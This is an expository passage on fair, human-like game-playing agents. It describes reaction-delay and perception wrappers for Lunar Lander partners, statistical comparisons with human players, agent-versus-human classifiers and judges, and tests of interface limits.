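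Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why the measure leaves out this kind of work. When someone solves a Rubik's cube, the choice of which face to turn counts as information, but placing the fingers and adjusting the grip do not. In people, the body and the lower levels of the nervous system handle these details. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that counting such unconscious signals would give a vastly higher rate (New York Times, 2024). These details matter to a game designer because people handle them imperfectly, while a raw interface handles them exactly, without any effort from the agent.

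### Partners with human delays and perception

Simmons and colleagues imposed several human limits at once on the partners their agent practised with, and compared the partners' play with people's. The game was a team version of Lunar Lander, in which players land a spacecraft using a main engine and two side thrusters. One player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

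A program called a wrapper sits between each partner and the game and imposes the limits in the table. Each partner has its own average delays and its own sensitivity to changes.

| Limit | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Processing what it sees | 80–110 ms on average | A 1983 model of people using computers |
| Moving | 60–80 ms on average | The same model |
| Recovery before a new input | 120–150 ms on average | Studies of the psychological refractory period |
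| Shortest key press | 80 ms | Research on button presses |
| Smallest noticeable change in speed | Based on 7–11% | Experiments on judging speed |
| Smallest noticeable change in tilt | Based on 4.5–8% | Experiments on judging angles |

The delays vary from one input to the next. Most are close to the partner's average and a few are much longer, as with human reaction times. Releasing a key doesn't trigger a new set of delays, because people find it easier to stop an action than to start one. The partner also has immediate access to which key it is pressing, just as a person can feel which key they are pressing.

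The perceptual limits follow Weber's law, which says that the smallest change people notice in a quantity is a fixed proportion of its current value. The wrapper keeps showing the partner an old value for speed or tilt until the true value differs from it by a set threshold, so a slow drift eventually becomes visible. Applied strictly, Weber's law would let a partner notice tiny changes when the craft is almost still or upright. Simmons and colleagues therefore added a minimum to the threshold for speed and a constant to the threshold for tilt. They also lowered the tilt threshold near the vertical and horizontal, where people judge angles best.

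However, the wrapper doesn't filter the craft's rate of rotation, and an agent can add up that rate over time to work out the tilt that the wrapper hides. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to extend the filter.

To see whether the partners played like people, they asked 20 people who were new to the game to make ten landings each on their own. Then 45 limited agents and 45 unlimited ones played from the same starting positions. The team described each player's style with 22 features, such as how long they held each key, and compared the groups by energy distance:

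*E*(*X*, *Y*) = 2*E*|*X* − *Y*| − *E*|*X* − *X*′| − *E*|*Y* − *Y*′|

*X* and *X*′ are two players picked at random from one group, *Y* and *Y*′ are two from the other, and *E* means the average. The formula doubles the average difference between players from different groups, then subtracts the average difference between players within each group. The result is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution.

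The limited agents were at a distance of 4.12 from the people, and the unlimited agents were at 7.41. When the team split the people at random into two halves, the halves were 1.19 apart on average, and 95% of the splits fell between 0.57 and 3.03. The limits made the agents more like people, but not indistinguishable from them. Some of the remaining distance may come from a difference in skill, since the people were beginners and the agents had trained extensively.

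| | People | Limited agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Average main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Time with no key pressed | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Time to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |

The limited agents were closer to people on 15 of the 22 features, but they rested less than people and corrected tilts in less than half the time people took. They took 131 milliseconds to correct a tilt, less than the 140 to 190 they needed on average to process a change and move, which suggests that they often anticipated the tilt. The wrapper left the rotation rate unfiltered, which would have helped them do so. They also varied less than people in how long they held the main engine on, although Simmons and colleagues had given each agent different limits.

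In the team game, an agent learned to run the main engine with 45 human-limited partners on the side thrusters. The researchers compared it with agents trained by three other methods, all with partners that had no human limits. They tested each agent with new partners of all four kinds, including the kind it had trained with.

| Partners in training | Score with the same kind | Score with other kinds |
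|---|---|---|
| 45 with human limits | 203 | 267 |
| 45 from a trained population | 278 | 243 |
| 45 from different stages of training | 280 | 233 |
| One that learned alongside the agent | 243 | 223 |

Of the four agents, only the one trained with limited partners scored higher with other kinds of partners than with the kind it had trained with. But Simmons and colleagues point out that it had trained with the hardest kind, since all four agents scored lowest with limited partners. When they compared pairs of agents on partners that neither had trained with, this agent did about as well as the agents from the two methods with 45 unlimited partners, and better than the one that had learned alongside a single partner.

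With the limited partners, the agent trained with human limits scored 21 points more than the agent trained on different stages but wasn't clearly ahead of the one trained on a population. So training with human limits didn't hurt the agent's performance with capable partners, and may have helped with slow ones. All these partners were programs, but Simmons and colleagues have planned a study in which 100 people will play with each type of agent.

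### Comparing errors and timings

A designer of a competitive agent could make a similar comparison with recordings of human players, measuring how often they miss, how late they respond and how long they take to switch tasks. Each situation has to be compared separately. Suppose a person makes a fifth of their clicks in battle, and misses 10% of those and 2% of the rest, for an overall miss rate of 3.6%. An agent that misses 3.6% of its clicks everywhere has the same overall rate, but in battle it misses about a third as often as the person.

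A program that learns to tell agents from people can find differences that the designer didn't think to measure. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a neural network to do this in a tactical war game, using numerical and spatial data from the matches. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.92. An earlier program that used only the numerical data scored 0.58, and a designer who relied on it might have concluded that the agents were hard to distinguish from people. Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence of a match unless the program is good and has detailed data.

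Not every difference between an agent and a human player gives the agent an advantage. Świechowski and Ślęzak describe players who do things for their own amusement, such as running in patterns to draw shapes with a trail of ice. An agent that never does this is easier to recognise as an AI, but that doesn't make the match less fair.

### Asking judges

People can judge whether a player seems human. In 2008 Philip Hingston proposed the BotPrize, a contest in which judges do this for players of the shooter Unreal Tournament 2004. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite a study in which judges were more accurate when they saw the player's character from outside than when they saw the game from the character's own viewpoint. Judges have little to go on in a simple game such as rock-paper-scissors, where even random choices look reasonable.

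Judges tend to notice odd behaviour, which may have little to do with dexterity. Korzekwa reports that the streamer Lowko became suspicious of an opponent on the StarCraft II ladder when it lifted its buildings into the air after it had clearly lost, which did nothing to help the agent win. He had to study the replay to discover that it used no control groups. Judges are even less likely to notice that an agent always responds 50 milliseconds sooner than a person would. Judges are most useful for checking whether an agent looks natural, which matters for a practice partner or a game character.

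### Testing the interface directly

Replays and judges' assessments cover only what an agent did in particular games. AlphaStar may seldom have commanded scattered units in one action, but it could have done so in an important match. A designer can test for such abilities by setting up situations in which a human limit should show. For example, the designer could launch one raid, then five at once, and time the last response. Other tests could vary the size of a target or the number of useful orders. People slow down as each of these tasks gets harder. If the agent doesn't, its interface lacks a human limit, even if its average speed matches a human's.

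An agent might also respond slowly because it has never practised defending against five raids, and a designer could mistake its inexperience for a human limit. To avoid this, the designer could train a separate copy on the test, rewarding only speed and accuracy. If that copy can't outperform a well-practised professional on the same test, the interface is probably strict enough in that respect. The designer would have to repeat the training with several tasks at once, because an agent may need its full allowance of actions, attention and accuracy for each one.
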